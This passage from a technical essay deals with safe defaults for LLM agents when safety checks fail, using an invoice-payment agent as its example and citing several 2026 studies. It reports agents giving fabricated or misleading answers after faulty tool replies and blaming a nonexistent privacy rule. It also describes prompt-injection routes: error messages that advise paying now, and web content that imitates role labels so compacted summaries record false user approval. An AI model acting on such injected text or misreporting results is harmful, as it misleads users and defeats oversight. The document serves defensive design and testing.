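Codewhale, a coding agent, runs part of a model's reply as Python whenever the reply contains a certain marker. In one run, the model refused a malicious request but mentioned the marker while explaining why, so Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

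Weng and colleagues then wrote the smallest patch they could for each of the 38 mechanisms, enforcing the missing rule in code. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. All of them stopped the original attack, and 35 also stopped a variant. Stopping an attack that the patch's author has already seen is a fairly easy test, and they judged that only 23 of the patches closed the hole completely. Some of the rest would need to judge meaning, which a fixed pattern can't do, and others would need a stronger sandbox than a small patch can provide.

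These results are good evidence for enforcing rules in code, but they contain very little about failed checks. The table compares fail-open handling with three other faults from the study.

| Fault | Gaps | Exploitable | Exploitable gaps where the missing rule would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| Check covers the main path only | 101 | 30 | 23 |
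| Model has more tools or authority than it needs | 90 | 15 | 10 |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 1 |

Fail-open handling was about as likely as the average gap to occur where an attack was possible, but it was almost never the reason the attack worked. Someone with a week to secure an agent would therefore do better to start by making the program reject calls to tools it didn't offer.

The single case in the last row probably understates the danger of failing open, because the tests covered harm from bad replies, whether written by an attacker or produced by a model's mistake, but not what happens when no reply comes. The tests also left out optional safety checks like Gemini CLI's, although people who switch such checks on rely on them. To measure the risk from outages, researchers would have to turn on each agent's checks, cut off the checking model in the middle of a task and count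 the forbidden actions that still went through.

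## A safe default, worked through

When a required check is down, a safe default lets the agent keep reading but stops it from changing anything. Ordinary code has to enforce this. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), researchers broadly agree that a model should not authorise its own actions and that code outside the model should make the final decision.

### Recording what happened

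For every response, the program records four things separately:

- whether the call completed
- whether the data fits its schema
- whether each required check ran, and what it found
- where the data came from

In the invoice case, a payment requires two checks on the supplier's account number. One compares the number in the supplier's record with the number on the invoice, and the other asks the bank-data service whether the account belongs to the supplier. While the bank-data service is down, the record for the account number looks like this:

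```
completed:  yes
schema:     fits
checks:     invoice_comparison = passed
            bank_data          = not checked
origin:     supplier API, account field
```

The program stores the origin for each field, because different people may have written the notes and the account number.

The program records each check as "passed", "refused" or "not checked", as in the Model Armor example. A missing field or an answer it doesn't recognize counts as "not checked". *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for agents whose users revise their instructions, likewise never counts an unknown condition as satisfied merely because nobody has observed a violation. The design also separates blocked actions from those that lack information or permission that a person could still supply. The invoice agent needs that distinction too, because an unchecked payment, unlike a refused one, can go ahead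 once the service recovers.

A check also has to cover the exact values in the action. If the bank-data service confirms one account number and the model then writes another into the payment call, the payment goes to an unchecked account. The program can prevent this by filling in the account number itself from the checked record.

### The decision table

The program combines these facts into a status and looks up what the agent may do.

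| Status of the response | Read only | Reversible change | Irreversible or external change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (every required check passed) | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Unverified (a required check is missing or incomplete) | Allow, labelled "unverified" | Hold until the check passes or a person confirms | Hold until the check passes or a person verifies the data another way |
| Refused (a required check found a problem) | Allow, labelled "refused" | Block | Block |
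| No data (the call failed or the data doesn't fit the schema) | Report the data as unavailable | Hold | Hold |

"Allow" applies only to actions that the user's task covers. If the request for an email appears only in the supplier's notes, the program rejects the email whatever the notes' status. For read-only work, the acting model receives extracted values or an isolated reader's answer, so even a refused response can't pass instructions to it directly.

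The last two columns differ in what a person must do to release a held action. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel. For example, a clerk can confirm that an invoice belongs in the "office supplies" folder by looking at it, but has to phone the supplier to verify who owns an account.

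Developers should sort tools by their effects rather than their names. A request for a web page can send data out in the URL, even though fetching a page looks like reading. Fetching a URL that the agent found in a response therefore belongs in the last column.

The whole default fits in two functions. External changes count as irreversible here.

```
def status(response, required):
    if response.completed != "yes" or response.schema != "fits":
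        return "no data"
    results = [response.checks.get(name) for name in required]
    if "refused" in results:
        return "refused"
    if results and all(r == "passed" for r in results):
        return "verified"
    return "unverified"
```

def decide(status, effect):
    if effect == "read only":
        return "unavailable" if status == "no data" else "allow with label"
    if status == "refused":
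        return "block"
    if status == "verified" and effect in ("reversible", "irreversible"):
        return "allow"
    return "hold"
```

The last line of each function handles unforeseen cases, such as a new tool whose effect no one has classified. *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents' actions, similarly denies or defers an action if a failure, a timeout or missing context prevents a decision.

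The words `results and` in the first function are easy to leave out, but they matter because Python's `all` returns true for an empty list. Without those words, if the file that lists the required checks failed to load, the program would mark every response as verified without checking anything. Model Armor's `NO_MATCH_FOUND` is misleading for the same reason when no filter has run.

An action often depends on several responses, and the program should allow a change only if all of them are verified.

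### Where the four views differ

People who hold any of the four views could use these records. They would probably agree about verified and refused responses, and would disagree mainly about unverified ones.

Those who rely on the model's training would let it read raw text so that it can see useful notes. The program could allow that and still hold the payment. Strict supporters of failing closed might also stop the agent from reading. They would be right wherever reading does the damage, as when a prompt containing a password is sent to an outside model. The read-only column comes from the view that unverified data may inform the agent's actions but not direct them.

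An operator who puts availability first would change "hold" to "allow and log" for many reversible changes. This is often sensible under the break-even rule, since moving a misfiled invoice takes a minute. The agent that sends tow trucks would also need a short list of emergency actions that the operator has approved in advance.

Such exceptions should depend on the fault as well as the action. An outage usually has nothing to do with the text that the agent is reading, but a filter that skipped a document for its length may have done so because of whoever wrote the document. The program can tell these cases apart by sending the filter a short, harmless text. If that fails too, the service is probably down. (An attacker who can overload the service would still benefit from the exception.)

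### Why a warning to the model isn't enough

A simpler design would give the model the status and let it decide what to do. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this design in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, using APIs that ignore part of a request and still report success. They found such silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

In the main benchmark, an agent asks a catalogue how many records meet several conditions. The program tests each count with extra queries. Suppose a catalogue has 100 liver samples, 40 of them from women. The counts for samples from women and samples not from women should add up to 100. If the API ignores the condition on sex, it returns 100 for both. The sum is then 200, so the count must be wrong.

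Dip and colleagues then varied what the program did with a count that failed the test. These are the averages for seven open models:

| Treatment of the failed count | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% |
| The model gets a warning | 70.1% |
| The model gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The program withholds the count and accepts only tested ones | 1.7% |

The warning alone barely helped, although 40% of the wrong answers after a warning mentioned it. Permission to abstain helped a lot on average, but the error rates of individual models still ranged from 0% to 59%.

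When the program accepted only tested counts but left the failed count visible, agents tried other queries until one passed the test. Three GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong answers in 31–36% of runs, compared with at most 1.4% when the program withheld the count. A model that can keep trying different queries can in effect upgrade a status without permission to edit it.

The program should therefore attach the label to the final answer, where a person will see it. If another program will use the answer and nobody will read the label, withholding the value is safer. Withholding doesn't recover the right number, though. With faults present, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent usually said it couldn't determine the count.

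### Handling error text

Providers' error messages can contain advice, and the safe default keeps that text away from the acting model. The program translates each error code into a fixed message that the developer wrote:

| What happened | What the model reads | Retries |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or status 503 (service unavailable) | "The service is not available." | Up to two |
| Status 401 or 403 (access refused) | "The service refused access. A person has to fix this." | None |
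| Malformed or partial data | "The data is not available." | One |
| A known code for a badly formatted field | "The account number has the wrong format." | One, after a correction |
| Anything else | "The call failed." | None |

Patel and Pai similarly recommend separating technical codes from help text, and say that an agent should ask the user before acting on a request in an error message. The provider's original wording can go into a log for developers, as long as no agent with powerful tools reads the log.

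A fixed message omits some detail, which can make agents more accurate. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, changed the reply at the same point in 27 tasks and tested four models. When the reply contained misleading partial data, agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs. When it said only that the data was unavailable, they did so in 16.0%. The plain message also raised correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5%, because more agents found the data elsewhere.

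The retry limits for outages, refusals and damaged data follow the rules that Kaynar and colleagues gave to a second model supervising the agent. Retrying is worthwhile for short faults. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), it raised the weakest agent's results on timeouts from three scenarios in ten to all ten. But it can't fix stale data, and it is dangerous for calls that change something. When Dip and colleagues tested a program that sent every call twice, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. The invoice program should retry a payment only if the payment service detects duplicates.

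The program should count attempts per invoice rather than per identical call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that after a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, but rarely with exactly the same arguments. A limit on identical calls would miss most of those repeats.

### Keeping the label in summaries and memory

Long tasks fill the context, so many agents summarise old steps and continue from the summary. If the summary contains only "the supplier's account ends in 4471", the model continues with no record that the number was unverified.

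*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined nine coding agents. Five of them turn the conversation into one long string before summarising it, with each speaker's role written as ordinary text. A web page or file could imitate that label, and in 87–100% of tests the summary then presented an outsider's words as the user's approval. This never happened in the other four agents, which keep the role in a separate field that the content can't alter.

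A program can also compare every approval in a summary with the user's stored messages. Dabirsiaghi found that this caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. Telling the summarising model to ignore injected instructions stopped only 13–25%.

Long-term memory needs the same treatment. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a proof by Louck that no defence based on a memory's content or lineage is reliable once summarising has disguised where the memory came from. The program therefore has to attach a record of the origin when it writes the memory.

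Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give a rule for combining sources. Each claim in a memory gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

$$\text{authority}(\text{claim}) \le \min_i \text{authority}(\text{source}_i).$$

Only an event that the platform records, such as a user's confirmation of a particular action, can raise the authority level. If the source information is missing, the program assumes the lowest level. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the authority level of the arguments with the risk of the action. A read can use arguments from external data, but a purchase requires the user's confirmation.

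In the synthetic tests that used memories written by one model, 93% of attacks succeeded without a defence. With the gate, none succeeded, and confirmed actions still worked. These results assume that the platform's source and risk labels are correct.

The rule applies to each claim separately, which keeps it practical. If the program labelled whole summaries, one unverified note would make the whole summary unverified, and clerks would have to keep reconfirming the same facts. A "verified" label also needs a date and the exact value it covers, because a match from March doesn't show who owns the account in November.

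### Seven replies from the bank-data service

Suppose the invoice comparison has passed and only the bank-data check remains. A naive program might handle it like this:

```
answer = None
if not known_supplier:
    try:
        answer = ask_bank(name, account).get("answer")
    except Exception:
        pass                     # keep the agent running
if answer != "no match":
    pay(account, 4800)
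```

The table compares this code with the safe default.

| Reply | Naive code | Check result | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, "match" | Pays | Passed | Pays |
| Timeout | Pays | Not checked | Retries twice, then holds |
| Status 200 with an empty body | Pays | Not checked | Retries once, then holds |
| Malformed (a login page instead of JSON) | Pays | Not checked | Retries once, then holds |
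| Unknown status, "close match" | Pays | Not checked | Holds and asks a clerk |
| Skipped, because of the "known supplier" flag | Pays | Not checked | Runs the check and holds until it passes |
| Error with advice to pay now and confirm later | Pays | Not checked | Holds, and the model reads "The call failed." |

The naive code pays in all seven cases, though only one reply confirms the account.

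When the bank-data service recovers, the program repeats the check. If the answer is "match", the program releases the payment without calling the model again. If the answer is "no match", the program blocks the payment and tells a clerk. Repeating the check won't help with a "close match", so a clerk phones the supplier.

Having a model interpret the odd replies would be a poor substitute for this code. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models empty, null, malformed or truncated data with status 200. In 56.6% of 396 valid runs, the models presented the reply as a genuine result, for example by telling the user that no profile existed. When the system prompt also stressed privacy, the models blamed a nonexistent privacy rule in a few answers. The program should therefore write the reason for a hold itself, such as "bank-data check timed out at 10:02", so the clerk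 knows what to fix.

### The property to test

The main requirement is that no fault may permit an action that a completed check would not have permitted. For every response $x$ and every fault $f$ that keeps a check from completing,

$$\text{Permitted}(x, f) \subseteq \text{Permitted}(x, \text{no fault}).$$

The naive code breaks this rule because it refuses to pay when the true answer is "no match" but pays when the call for the same account number times out. In the decision table, an unverified response or a failed call never permits more than a refusal does, so an attacker gains nothing when an answer is lost. An operator who allows reversible changes during outages gives up this protection for those changes. The rule covers only what the program permits on its own, since a clerk who phones the supplier is in effect carrying out another check.

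The two functions are small enough to test completely. The completion and schema fields can each be positive, negative or missing. Each of the two checks can be passed, refused, not checked, missing or an unknown value. With three types of action and one unknown type, that makes

$$3 \times 3 \times 5^2 \times 4 = 900$$

combinations, which a computer can try in well under a second.

The whole agent needs testing too, because another part of the program could still ignore the results of correct functions. Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck, one of several tools researchers have built for this in 2026, records every tool response in a normal run, then repeats the run with only one response changed. Its 12 types of fault include timeouts, stale data and silently empty replies. After a fix, the developer can run the same fault again. For the invoice agent, the normal run should end in "no match".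 The tester then replaces that reply with each fault in turn and confirms that no payment goes out.

A script that always proposes the payment can replace the model in these tests, because the program should hold the payment whatever the model outputs. Weng and colleagues likewise passed bad values directly to agents' real code before testing whether a model would produce them. Tests with real models are still needed to measure how much useful work the agent completes.

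Faults need to outlast the retries. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and injects errors, delays, dropped replies and damaged data. The mix of faults is based on reports from 1,774 public MCP projects, and 91% of the faults in it are permanent. Public bug reports probably overstate that share, since a fault that disappears is harder to report. A proxy can't imitate a skipped check, because there is no call to intercept. The tester has to set the "known supplier" flag or remove the check from the program's configuration.

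A test can also pass because the fault never occurred. In Kraishan's experiments, faults aimed at a particular tool took effect in only 71–74% of trials, mostly because the agent never called the tool. Kraishan therefore first confirmed that the fault injector did not affect normal runs and that each fault occurred exactly once. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in what the agent learned afterwards. An invoice agent might not pay only because it gave up or found another record. The test should therefore confirm that the program recorded "not checked" and held a payment that the model had proposed.

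It should also include ordinary runs that end in "match", to confirm that the program still pays.

### What the default cannot catch

The default can't detect a completed check that gives the wrong answer. Park and colleagues' checking model missed some sensitive prompts while working normally, and the default would have marked them as verified. If a fault or a hostile operator changes "no match" to "match", the program won't hold the payment.

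Extra tests of a response help only with the faults they can detect. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing their design, and on these, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller drop than in the main benchmark. All the remaining errors came from counts that were wrong but added up correctly. An attacker who controls the API and knows the test can also return false data that is consistent enough to pass it.

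Configuration mistakes can cause similar failures. If a developer classifies sending an email as reversible, the agent can send one after only a quick confirmation from a clerk. If nobody adds the invoice comparison to the required checks, the agent can again pay into an account that the supplier still owns but no longer uses.

Some frauds would pass every check in the example. Suppose a thief registers a company, opens a bank account in its name, gets the company onto the supplier list and sends a €4,800 invoice for goods that nobody ordered. The account numbers agree, the bank-data service correctly returns "match", and the agent pays. To stop that payment, the paying company would also have to require a check of each invoice against an order and a delivery.
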